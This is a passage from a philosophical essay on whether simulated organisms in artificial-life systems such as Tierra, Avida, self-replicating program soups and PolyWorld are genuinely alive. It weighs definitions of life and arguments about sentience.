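2. Life is a physical process.
3. There are criteria that distinguish living things from non-living things.
4. An artificial organism must perceive a reality, R2, which is as real to it as our reality, R1, is to us.
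5. R1 and R2 have the same ontological status, which means that neither is more real than the other.
6. We can learn about realities in general, including our own, by studying different versions of R2.

Rasmussen thinks the first three steps already show that life in a computer is possible. But the same reasoning applies to fire. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, fire is a physical process, and we have criteria for telling what is on fire. It doesn't follow that simulating a fire in a computer would produce a real one. To conclude that simulated life is life, we need the further premise that simulating life, unlike simulating fire, produces the real thing.

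The later steps might help, since they imply that a simulated fire is real within its own world. The philosopher John Sullins objects that this is circular. As Rennard reports, Sullins says that an artificial world would have to be equivalent to ours before it could produce organisms that were truly alive. Rasmussen therefore can't use those organisms to show that the two worlds are equivalent. Rasmussen's fourth step has a similar problem, because it begins with an organism that perceives things, and it is disputed whether the prey in the example world are organisms or perceive anything.

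Rennard finds Sullins's argument interesting but isn't convinced. He repeats Rasmussen's question of why one reality should have priority over the other, and adds that nobody has proved ours is the most basic, though it undoubtedly contains life. Rennard is right that R2's dependence on R1 can't by itself rule out life in R2. Switching off the computer ends R2 and leaves R1 much as it was, which is one reason to give R1 priority. But if our universe turned out to depend on something deeper, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been alive. So a simulated world might contain life, but this argument gives us no reason to think that any particular one does.

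Rennard takes computational organisms seriously mainly because he thinks they differ from simulations. In his view, a simulation does what its designers decided, whereas an artificial world's behaviour emerges from local rules, and even its designer can't predict it. He thinks the grounds are "quite weak" for calling chemical proto-organisms alive but not computational ones with the same emergent properties.

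Unpredictability isn't enough to make Tierra more than a simulation, however. A weather model also produces storms from local rules about air, heat and moisture. Its designers can't predict the storms without running it, but the storms are still only simulated. Tierra's self-copying is a better reason to say that it is more than a simulation, because the copying would be real even if Ray had predicted every step.

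Rennard, again citing Sullins, also doubts that anyone can prove or refute computationalism, here the view that a computer can reproduce any physical process. However precise a measurement is, critics can say that a finer one would show continuous change, and supporters can say it would show discrete steps. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, likewise found neither a convincing example of a living system in a computer nor a hard argument that life can't be modelled as a computation. But settling computationalism wouldn't settle whether a simulated organism is alive. Harnad grants that a simulation could match the biosphere in every detail but denies that it would contain any life.

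### Chalmers on virtual objects

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. They are data structures in physical computers, and they have real effects on one another and on people. On this view, a prey animal in the example world is real, not an illusion or a fiction. A pattern of voltages represents its energy, and the animal can cause a predator's record to change.

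This also weakens Olson's comparison with novels. Running the example world produces records that affect one another in the computer, whereas Tolkien's description of a dragon doesn't produce anything that interacts with his description of a hobbit.

But Chalmers separates whether a virtual object exists and has effects from whether it is a genuine member of the kind it appears to belong to. In his view, a virtual calculator is a genuine calculator because it calculates, while a virtual kitten is a real digital object but not a genuine kitten. His view therefore implies that the prey are real, but leaves open whether they are alive. That depends on whether doing what living things do is enough to make something alive, as calculating is enough to make something a calculator.

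Chalmers also argues that if we have spent our whole lives in a perfect simulation, our tables and cats are still real, even though they ultimately consist of bits. If we were in such a simulation, it would be odd to say that no cat had ever been alive, so being digital would not be enough to stop something from being alive. Harnad would have to disagree, or say that such a simulation isn't just symbols. Whether we have good reason to think we might be in a simulation is a separate dispute. According to *Are We Sims?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, together with two further assumptions, implies that we probably are, but the likeness between a brain and the hardware that simulates it is not enough to support the argument.

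Such cats would be very different from the prey in the example world. Their digital enzymes would keep rebuilding their digital cells, and the word "alive" would always have referred to things like them. A prey animal has four numbers that do nothing to maintain one another, and we learned the word "alive" from animals that are not in a computer.

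## What evolution inside computers has produced

Evolution among Tierra's self-copying programs produced parasites and faster ways of copying. How far this kind of evolution can go matters to anyone who thinks evolution is what makes things alive. Researchers have since tested whether it can build something complicated, what happens when programs can hunt one another, and whether self-copying programs can arise without anyone writing the first one.

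### How Avida works

A group at Caltech, inspired by Tierra, created Avida in 1993. As in Tierra, each digital organism is a program that copies itself and has its own simulated processor. Unlike Tierra, Avida places its programs on a grid, one to a square, and gives them extra processor time for completing logic tasks. Adami calls this their energy metabolism, though it isn't a metabolism in the sense Boden thinks life requires.

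In the best-known Avida experiment, published in 2003 as *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a grid of 3,600 squares. When a program copies itself, Avida puts the offspring at random on the parent's square or one of the eight around it. The program that was there dies, so the population stays the same size.

Every run began with identical copies of an ancestor 50 instructions long. It needed only 15 of these to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another of the 26 kinds. Each copy also had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring therefore had 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations on average, or one for every four or five births.

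For the logic tasks, a program reads two strings of 32 bits (0s and 1s) and writes a third. If the third string is the correct answer for one of nine logic functions, Avida runs the program faster. The simplest function, NOT, swaps 0s and 1s, and performing it doubles the program's speed. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and performing it multiplies the speed by 32. All 32 bits must be right, and a program gets each reward only once in its life.

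EQU is hard because programs have only one logic instruction, "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Computing EQU takes at least five nand operations. One way to do it for inputs A and B is:

1. P = nand(A, B)
2. Q = nand(A, P)
3. R = nand(B, P)
4. S = nand(Q, R)
5. EQU = nand(S, S)

If A and B are both 1, these steps give 0, 1, 1, 0 and finally 1, which is correct because the inputs agree. A program also needs instructions that read the inputs, keep track of intermediate results and write out the answer. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

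### How the hardest function evolved

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations for almost 16,000 generations each, counting a generation as the time the ancestor took to copy itself. No single mutation could have given the ancestor even the simplest logic function, yet 23 of the 50 populations evolved the logic function EQU.

The researchers then rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations. None evolved it, although they produced more genomes on average (about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the earlier populations). In a further 360 populations, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and 124 populations still evolved EQU. So EQU depended on rewards for simpler functions, but not on any particular one or pair of them.

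The simpler functions helped because evolution reused their code. In one closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, since replacing any one of those with a blank destroyed the ability. It also needed 22 of the 35 for simpler functions.

The researchers could also trace this program's complete ancestry. It was 111 steps from the original ancestor, and each step involved one or more mutations. Forty-five steps were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genome, but one of them produced the mutation that led to EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared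 too, so that route to EQU had depended on it. The same was true in two of the other 22 populations.

This is good evidence that random mutation and selection can build a complex ability from simpler ones. The obvious objection is that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that complex features need useful intermediate stages in evolutionary theory as Darwin presented it, and that EQU never evolved without them.

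The reply is convincing as a defence of evolutionary theory, but it doesn't show that Avida's evolution has no limit. People chose the nine functions, and the most common program at the end of the closely studied run could already perform all nine. Its descendants could still evolve to copy themselves faster, but the experiment rewarded no harder function. It didn't prescribe how programs had to perform each function, and the 23 populations evolved different ways to perform EQU.

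Adami goes further, arguing that self-copying programs like these should be "considered on an equal footing" with bacteria. He compares them to a wave in a computer's memory. If neighbouring places in the memory were programmed to affect one another like weights joined by springs, a disturbance would travel through it. He says this would be a real wave, unlike one that exists only as the solution to an equation, and he thinks self-copying programs are real in the same way. But a real wave isn't alive, so showing that the programs are real doesn't show that they are alive.

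### Predators and prey in Avida

The standard version of Avida has no hunting, and Adami wrote in his 2002 overview that nothing about predators and prey could be learned from it. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues added an attack instruction in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013). If a program executes it while facing a prey organism and the attack succeeds, the prey dies and the attacker gains 10 per cent of the food the prey had eaten. An organism needs ten units of food to breed, so a predator whose prey had each eaten ten units would have to kill ten of them.

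The simulated world was a grid of 251 by 251 squares where food grew back after prey ate it. Each run started with nine identical prey that wandered at random and tried to eat wherever they were. Predators arose only when a mutation put the attack instruction into an organism's program and the organism used it successfully. The researchers ran 30 populations in which predators could evolve and 30 in which they couldn't, for about 19,500 generations of prey.

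The organisms could also evolve to use sensors. A sensor covered a wedge extending 10 squares in front of the organism and returned eight numbers, including the distance to an object and the number of similar objects in view. These numbers had no effect unless the organism's code used them. In the example world, by contrast, a rule makes every animal move towards the nearest food it can detect, and evolution can change only how far away it can detect food.

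Predators evolved code for finding individual prey, turning towards them, chasing them and attacking. Prey evolved to gather food while avoiding predators. In populations with predators, an average of 9.4 per cent of the instructions that prey executed used sensor data, compared with 5.0 per cent in populations without predators. Obstacles made no detectable difference.

The researchers checked whether these changes were improvements by releasing predators from the middle of each run among prey from different times in the same run. The predators attacked the earliest prey most successfully and the latest prey least successfully. The prey kept getting better at avoiding attack even while their use of sensor data barely changed. The researchers call this a strategy chase, in which the prey try different behaviour that is no more complex than before.

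Evolving with predators also made the prey better at finding food. When the researchers altered the sensors so that prey could no longer detect food, prey that had evolved with predators lost about 10 per cent of their fitness (food eaten over a lifetime divided by the time needed to reproduce), while prey that had evolved without them lost almost none. A typical population that had evolved with predators won 23 or 24 of 30 competitions in new worlds without predators. The researchers think that evolution had reused code for detecting and fleeing predators to detect and approach food.

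So hunting can evolve as behaviour, even if people supply the means. That is a large advance on the example world, where hunting is a fixed rule. But in other ways the organisms are closer to the example world's prey than to Tierra's programs. An organism reproduces by executing one instruction that makes the whole copy, so it contains no copying procedure of its own. Eating is still a transfer between numbers. Avida blocked kills whenever there were fewer than 700 prey, so predators could never wipe them out as Wa-Tor's sharks could. The study's score for "behavioral intelligence" is based on the use of sensor data. An automatic door would score high too, because almost everything it does depends on its sensor, so a high score needn't mean much intelligence.

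### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with an ancestor that a person wrote. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes instead. Their "soup" contained 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each. In BFF, the simple programming language they mainly used, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, zero can end a loop, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code.

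The simulation repeats three operations:

1. It picks two strings at random and joins them end to end, making 128 bytes.
2. It runs the result as a single program, which can overwrite any of its own bytes.
3. It cuts the result in half and puts both halves back in the soup.

Strings get no rewards, and their number never changes. But a string may happen to contain a loop that copies a byte, moves both pointers and repeats. If the pointers are in suitable places, the loop writes a copy of itself over the other string. Two strings can then do this, and later perhaps four. One loop copied itself backwards, but the copy still worked because the loop read the same in both directions.

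A soup full of copies compresses into a much smaller file than a random soup, so the researchers used compressed size to tell when replicators had taken over. They ran several controls, most of them 1,000 times. An epoch is one round of pairings.

| Type of run | Length in epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with occasional random mutations | 16,000 | 40 per cent |
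| No mutations | 16,000 | About the same |
| No mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50 per cent |
| Standard, but stopped early | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Stopped early, with one hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22 per cent |

The last two rows show that most of the successful runs did not start with a replicator already present by chance. A replicator present at the start had enough time to take over within 128 epochs, and about one in five would have done so. Replicators also arose in runs without mutations, so random changes to bytes weren't needed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

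Replicators never arose on their own in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, although hand-written ones spread easily. The shortest one the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suspect that replicators arise more easily where a very short program can copy itself.

### Follow-up experiments from 2026

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, question part of that explanation. They built a test that detects a replicator directly, without waiting for it to take over. This let them compare the interacting soup with a search that generates random strings and tests each one by itself.

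| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Strings interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because pointers 64 bytes apart point to the same position in each of the two joined strings, so copying can start at once.

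Interaction was therefore about six times faster than the simplest random search, but much slower than random search with a better mix of bytes. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. Replicators do need interaction to spread, because a string that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto.

The researchers also tested whether replicators in BFF are built from smaller pieces that earlier copying joined. They cancelled interactions that would have joined pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly when the limit was low, but no longer took over. Replicators appeared even with limits that ruled out copying altogether, though much more slowly.

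These results change the explanation of how replicators first appear, but not the main finding of 2024, which is that nobody had to write the first one. In BFF this is less remarkable than it sounds, because replicators are common enough for blind search to find.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined the soup with tasks like Avida's. The experiment started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine language of a real processor, the Z80. The programs were divided among 32 grids, each with its own polynomial to calculate (a formula such as x² + 3x). A program that calculated its grid's polynomial correctly was more likely to interact with another program, but it was not automatically copied.

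The ability to copy and the ability to solve tasks both evolved. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying replaced them. These had room for other code, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The new replicators survived mutations better, so they spread even without tasks, but they spread faster when there were tasks.

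As in the 2003 Avida experiment, simpler solutions helped with harder ones. Programs solved nothing harder than linear formulas when the grids were completely separate, but some grids evolved solutions to quadratic and cubic formulas when 5 per cent of pairings could be with a program from anywhere in the population. Programs that had to evolve their own copying took a wider variety of evolutionary routes, but they solved fewer of the hard tasks than programs in a version where the system did the copying. Many of these researchers also worked on the 2024 paper, so neither follow-up is an independent replication.

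### Is a replicator that takes over alive?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues identify life, for their purposes, with self-replicating programs that arise and become dominant. The soup does behave differently once such programs take over, but one of the team's own results suggests that this definition is too broad. On another simulated processor, the 8080, the replicators always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated. Running these bytes writes them again elsewhere in memory, and it is hard to believe that being good at filling a memory makes them alive.

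The replicators also depend heavily on the system that runs them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares them with the self-replicating structures in Nils Barricelli's much earlier work, which also arose without a design. It notes that *Computational Life* uses a fixed interpreter to carry out the instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such programs with the self-copying patterns of von Neumann and Langton, which themselves contain the machinery that builds the copy.

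Bacteria also rely on chemistry they didn't make, but they use it to build enzymes and membranes, while a BFF replicator only rewrites bytes. The soup strengthens the case for living programs by showing that replicators can arise without anyone writing them. Langton, who wanted organisms with purposes that no designer chose, would count this in their favour, but it doesn't give them a metabolism or make them maintain themselves.

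### Has any system evolved without limit?

Ray's and Bedau's views of life require evolution that keeps producing new adaptations, not just replication and a few adaptations. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes nature's inventiveness as the feature that most strongly distinguishes living things from non-living ones. But researchers do not fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025).

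One way to measure it is with Bedau and Norman Packard's activity statistics, which record how long genes or other components persist while selection acts on them. A useless gene can persist for a while by luck, so researchers compare the system with a "neutral shadow", a version that is similar in all relevant respects except that no gene affects survival or reproduction. If, for example, a gene lasts for 400 steps in the real system, while genes in the shadow rarely last for more than 150, the difference is evidence that selection kept the gene. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Bedau notes, a useless gene can also last by being linked to a useful one.

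*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) explains how to use these statistics to test whether evolution is unbounded. Evolution counts as unbounded if new components keep arising and persisting beyond what chance would explain, and if the number of different components, their average accumulated activity, or both grow without limit. Since every run ends, researchers can only infer from the trend that growth would continue.

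*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau applied his statistics to two artificial life models, Tierra and Echo, and found unbounded evolution in neither. But Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2008), in *Cascade of complexity in evolving predator-prey dynamics*, say that complexity grows without limit in their simulation of predators and prey.

Whether evolution in a computer counts as unbounded also depends on the measure. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) requires a system to run long enough without repeating itself and to do things it would not do in isolation. Some grid worlds similar to the Game of Life meet both conditions when their rules change with the state of the system. Neither condition requires reproduction or selection, so meeting them doesn't show that anything has evolved in Darwin's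 sense.

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) calls open-ended evolution in artificial systems a fundamental challenge and says most such systems eventually stop becoming more complex. Cicala and colleagues say the 32-byte limit was one reason their programs could not become more complex.

The example world would fail Bedau and Packard's test because seeing further stops affecting how prey move once they can always see some grass. New values for sight would keep appearing forever, since an offspring's sight can differ from its parent's by any small amount, but after that point they should last no longer than in the neutral shadow. Avida's programs can evolve new code as well as new numbers, so they have far more room to improve before they reach a limit.

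If a system did pass the test for open-ended evolution, it would have one of the most impressive features of life on Earth, but this would not show that its members were alive. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* considers the same test for cultures, and a culture could pass it without its songs, for example, being alive.

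## Whether a definition of life could settle the question

We seem to need a definition of life to say whether songs or programs are alive. Koh and Ling (2013) list 135 definitions in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, the oldest from 1802. One reads, in full, "It's alive if it can die." They also report that Edward Trifonov compared 123 definitions to find what they had in common, and arrived at "self-reproduction with variations". Tierra's programs meet that definition. But the comparison only shows what people who define life tend to mention, and they could all have overlooked something.

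### The word "chemical" in NASA's definition

NASA's definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Its framers used "self-sustaining" to exclude systems that need constant outside intervention. "Darwinian evolution" requires that copying errors can be copied. A crystal can seed new crystals, but they don't inherit its flaws, so crystals don't qualify.

Tierra as a whole arguably meets every part of this definition except the word "chemical". It ran overnight without Ray's help, and its programs pass on their copying errors. Requiring life to be chemical would also exclude every other simulation, including Langton's imagined simulation of the entire biosphere, whatever the simulated organisms did.

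This isn't an argument against strong artificial life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* makes a similar point, that defining life as "carbon-based reproducing entities" would rule out silicon-based life by fiat and wouldn't convince anyone who found the definition unintuitive. Someone could defend the word "chemical" with Boden's argument that only chemistry can build and maintain a body. But then her argument, rather than the definition, would be the reason for excluding the simulations.

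NASA has a practical reason to include the word "chemical" in its definition, since it needs to know what to look for on other planets and its instruments can detect chemicals. The encyclopedia calls this an operational definition, one that narrows researchers' search and can tolerate some counterexamples. It notes that the definition might include viruses and exclude mules. Such a definition can work well for that search without helping us decide whether software is alive.

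### Defining water before molecular theory

The philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that trying to define life now is like trying to define water before there was a theory of molecules. Defining water as a clear liquid that quenches thirst would have excluded muddy water and ice. Alchemists also called nitric acid "strong water", and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid "royal water". People needed a theory of molecules, rather than more thought about the word, to group ice and steam with water and leave out the acids.

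Biologists still have no such theory, partly because they know of only one example of life. Langton hoped to create others, but a program can serve as a second example only if we already know that it is alive. Tierra's programs have no metabolism in the sense Boden thinks life requires. That could mean life doesn't need metabolism, or it could mean the programs aren't alive, and we can't find out which by studying them more closely.

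If Cleland and Chyba are right, nobody can yet say for certain whether Tierra's programs are alive, but some cases are clearer. People knew that a painting of a lake contained no water long before anyone knew about molecules. Similarly, we can conclude without a theory of life that the prey in the example world are not alive, because their eating and breeding are only labels for what the main program does.

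The comparison also works only if life is one kind of thing. Life may be more like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals that look alike. Perhaps a future theory will explain metabolism and self-maintenance in one way and evolution in another. "Alive" would then cover two kinds of thing, and Tierra's programs might belong to one of them.

### Machery's dilemma

The philosopher Machery (2011) argues in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* that defining life is impossible if we mean the everyday concept and pointless if we mean a scientific one.

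His argument about the everyday concept of life draws on psychology. If people understood "murder" as "kill" plus further conditions, they should take longer to process it than "kill", but experiments by Jerry Fodor and his colleagues found no difference. People are also quicker to classify typical members of a category than atypical ones. A definition wouldn't explain this, because a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does. One leading theory is that people compare a thing with the features typical of a category, none of which is strictly necessary.

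If the concept of being alive works like this, Tierra's programs have some of its typical features and lack others, and no hidden rule in our minds settles whether they are alive. We could ignore enough of people's judgements to make the rest fit a definition, but Machery points out that there are probably many ways to do this and no good reason to prefer one.

*The Meaning of 'Life'* (2025) gives another reason for doubt: people don't agree on what a definition should cover. Elephants and oak trees are clearly alive, but viruses, prions and plasmids (small pieces of DNA that can pass between bacteria) are questionable. A definition that is right about elephants may still be wrong about viruses, where we have no agreed answer to check it against.

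The problem with scientific concepts of life is that there are too many. Researchers who study the origin of life want a definition that includes very simple systems. Supporters of artificial life need a demanding one, because a program that meets a weak definition won't impress critics. The ability to evolve is a poor test for a space probe, which won't stay on a planet long enough to observe any evolution. Machery expects different fields to settle on different definitions. Requiring things to meet all of these definitions, or at least one, would only add another to the list. He is sympathetic to letting each field use its own, but says this concedes that nothing can decide between the definitions.

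This part of Machery's argument depends on a prediction. One objection is that brewers, sailors and chemists had different interests in water, yet one theory of what it is served them all. Machery replies to this kind of objection that nature rarely provides a single way to classify things, so living things may not form one natural kind. He therefore disagrees with Cleland and Chyba mostly about whether there is one thing for a theory of life to discover.

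Machery also clarifies what counterexamples such as the mule can show. Scientists with different theories of life share only the everyday concept, so a counterexample has to appeal to that. Mules show that evolutionary definitions depart from what people ordinarily call alive, but the capacity to evolve could still be an important category for science.

### Life as a single family tree

The philosopher Carlos Mariscal and the biologist Ford Doolittle suggest treating life as an individual rather than a kind of thing, much as many philosophers of biology now treat a species. They call this individual "Life", with a capital letter. It began with the last common ancestor of everything now living on Earth and includes all of that ancestor's descendants. Organisms belong to it by descent rather than resemblance, as people belong to a family.

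Mules belong to Life, but no simulated organism does, because none descends from that ancestor. Ray wrote the first program in Tierra himself. Animals on another planet that had a separate origin wouldn't belong either, even if they were intelligent. So excluding Tierra from Life implies only that its programs lack the right ancestry.

We could still ask how closely simulated organisms resemble parts of Life. Mariscal and Doolittle think that our interests determine which resemblances matter, and that debates about whether something counts as life are futile.

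Their proposal does little to answer the question people usually have in mind. If we met animals from another planet and wondered whether they were alive, learning that they were not related to us wouldn't help. Ancestry also can't distinguish a living lion from a dead one, and neither can membership in an evolving population.

### How one definition treats Tierra

Koh and Ling are more optimistic about definitions. Their definition starts with seven requirements proposed by the biochemist Daniel Koshland. They also count an incomplete thing as alive if it contains a program and can convert a larger living system to its own purposes. They take this idea from Patrick Forterre's work on viruses. They conclude that some computer viruses, and perhaps other digital organisms, are as alive as bacteria.

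We can apply the seven requirements to Tierra and the example world, reading them roughly as Koh and Ling read them for computer viruses.

| Requirement | Program in Tierra | Prey in the example world |
|---|---|---|
| A program that describes the system | Yes: its instructions | No: the rules are in the main program |
| A way for that program to change | Yes: mutations and copying errors | Only its value for sight can change |
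| Separation from its surroundings | Yes: a protected block of memory | Yes: a separate record |
| Energy for some form of metabolism | Yes, if using electricity and processor time is enough | Yes, if depending on electricity is enough |
| Regeneration or reproduction | Yes: it copies itself | No: the main program makes the offspring |
| Adaptation to hazards | Yes, over generations | Slight: sight can evolve |
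| Processes that don't interfere with one another | Yes, if a procedure counts as a set of reactions | No: it has no procedures |

The prey clearly fail, largely because the main program does everything for them. Tierra's programs pass, but only on one reading of the energy requirement. Koh and Ling accept Eugene Spafford's argument that a computer virus has a metabolism because it uses electricity and processor time. Boden would say that this isn't metabolism in the sense that matters. Tierra's programs fail if we keep the other six requirements but read this one her way or replace it with autopoiesis. Which reading people choose will depend on whether they already agree with Ray or Boden.

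The wording of the full definition seems to support Boden's view, since it requires an energy system "for self-sustenance", and Tierra's programs use their processor time to copy themselves.

Koh and Ling's other examples also depend on how far they stretch a word. They treat executing an instruction as equivalent to a chemical reaction. But they think it overstretches the term to say that an operating system regenerates when it recovers from an error, and they conclude that operating systems are not alive. A critic could say that calling an executed instruction a reaction stretches that term at least as much.

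They check their definition against bacteria, laptops, scientific papers and songs to see whether it includes too much or too little. This is a sensible way to catch a bad definition. But it relies on our already knowing which things are alive, so it can't settle a case like Tierra, where people disagree about what is alive.

### Comparing systems on several dimensions

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest that scientists may do better to study several dimensions of living systems than to look for a sharp line between life and non-life. Their examples include reproduction, growth, metabolism, heredity, learning and responsiveness. Researchers can focus on different dimensions without contradicting one another.

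Here is how five cases compare on some of these dimensions, with self-maintenance added. "Metabolism" is meant in Boden's strictest sense.

| Dimension | Prey in the example world | Program in Tierra | Virus | Mule | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Main program does it | Copies itself | Only with a host cell | Almost never | Divides |
| Heredity with variation | In one number | In all its code | Yes | Inherits, but rarely passes anything on | Yes |
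| Metabolism | No | No | None of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | No | Almost none | Almost none | Yes | Yes |
| Responsiveness | Moves towards food | Finds and runs nearby code | Attaches to certain cells | Wide-ranging | Can move towards food |
| Learning | No | No | No | Yes | Very limited, if any |

Tierra's programs resemble viruses. Both are good at passing on variations but do little or nothing to maintain themselves, while mules maintain themselves but pass on little or no variation. People can agree on every entry in the virus column and still disagree about whether viruses are alive, and the same is true of Tierra's programs.

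If we added up the entries to say how alive each thing is, as Farmer and Belin's view that life comes in degrees might suggest, the total would depend on how much weight we gave each dimension. Suppose we score the first four rows from 0 to 2. A program in Tierra might get 2, 2, 0 and 0, and a mule 0, 1, 2 and 2, so the mule scores higher, by 5 to 4. If we think evolution matters more and double the first two scores, the program scores higher, by 8 to 6. To defend our choice of weights, we would need the same arguments that people already give for and against defining life by evolution.

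Witkowski and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem because they don't propose a total. The table is still open to Harnad's objection that a simulation may only represent a property. The prey "move" towards "food" in the sense that a number for their position changes, and someone has to decide whether that belongs in the same row as a bacterium's swimming.

### What we lose without a yes or no

If we stop asking whether simulated organisms are alive, proponents of strong artificial life no longer have a clear claim to make. Ray wanted to synthesise life. He could instead say that he synthesised things that copy themselves and evolve, which Boden could accept. This is more precise but less exciting, and it leaves out the controversial claim that these things are alive.

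A table with separate rows would also leave out part of what a theory of life is supposed to explain. Bedau wanted to know why the properties of living things go together, and listing them separately doesn't answer that. Cleland and Chyba's comparison with water gives a reason to keep looking for an answer, because people who only listed water's properties would never have learned what those properties had in common.

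In some cases we need a line between the living and the dead. A doctor has to say whether a patient has died, and can't only report that the patient scores lower than yesterday on several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, after decades of debate, physicians chose whole-brain death as their criterion because irreversibility mattered most for their purposes, rather than because they had discovered a new fact about death. People could draw a line for programs in the same way, but there is less need for one unless being alive matters morally in itself, a possibility that Witkowski and Schwitzgebel take seriously.

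The claim that only living things can have feelings would need rewording too. It could mean that feeling requires a metabolism, or self-maintenance, or a history of evolution. The prey in the example world have no metabolism and don't maintain themselves, so on either of the first two readings they feel nothing. Programs in Tierra have evolved, so the third reading wouldn't rule out feelings in them, but it wouldn't give any reason to think they have feelings.

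## Testing simulated animals for signs of sentience

One possible reason to think a simulated organism has feelings is that it resembles an animal we already believe has them. Jason Resch put this argument to a mailing list in *Is Artificial Life Conscious?* (2022). He described "bots" controlled by neural networks, sets of simulated neurons that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. The networks had evolved by natural selection, and the bots could adapt to changes and learn to tell food from poison. If worms or insects are conscious because they have brains and evolved, Resch asked, why wouldn't the bots be conscious for the same reasons?

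This is an argument from parity, the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. One participant agreed, assuming that a conscious state is simply an algorithm, so that a worm and a program running the worm's algorithm would have the same experience. But that reasoning would apply only to an exact copy of a worm's brain, and Resch's bots don't run any worm's algorithm.

Russell Standish replied that most insects can't be conscious, and that most simulated organisms are simpler than insects. He reasoned that if ants were conscious, they would vastly outnumber conscious humans, so it would be surprising to find oneself a human and not an ant. Resch found this compelling but not conclusive. The argument assumes that we should reason as if someone had picked us at random from all conscious beings. By similar reasoning, an Icelander could doubt that people in India are conscious, since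 they outnumber Icelanders by several thousand to one.

A bigger problem for Resch is that researchers don't usually conclude that an animal has feelings because it has an evolved brain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), he counts insects as candidates but seems fairly confident that nematode worms only react to stimuli, although nematodes have evolved brains too. For the parity argument to work, simulated animals would have to provide the same kind of specific evidence that insects do.

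### How PolyWorld works

Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld is a good place to look for signs of sentience, because its simulated organisms, or agents, have more in common with animals than those in most simulations. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes Yaeger's attempt to find out whether complex behaviour could emerge without anyone programming it. The agents live on a flat surface with food and a few walls, and each agent's neural network controls everything it does.

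At each step, the program draws a 22-by-22-pixel picture of the world from the agent's position. It turns the row of pixels just above the middle into inputs for the network, usually between 1 and 16 each for red, green and blue. The network's two other inputs are the agent's energy level and a random number. Its seven outputs control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of the agent's face.

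A neuron multiplies the activity of each neuron connected to it by the strength of the connection and adds the results to get x. Its own activity is then 1/(1 + e<sup>−αx</sup>), where α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and a neuron receives 0.9 through a connection of strength 2 and 0.5 through a connection of strength −1. Then x is 1.3 and the neuron's activity is about 0.79.

The network learns by changing the strengths of its connections. After each step, the connection from neuron j to neuron i changes by

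η(a<sub>i</sub> − 0.5)(a<sub>j</sub> − 0.5)

where a<sub>j</sub> is the activity of the sending neuron, a<sub>i</sub> is the activity of the receiving neuron one step later, and η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a sender at 0.9 and a receiver at 0.8 strengthen their connection by 0.012. If the receiver is at 0.2, the connection weakens by the same amount. This is a version of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

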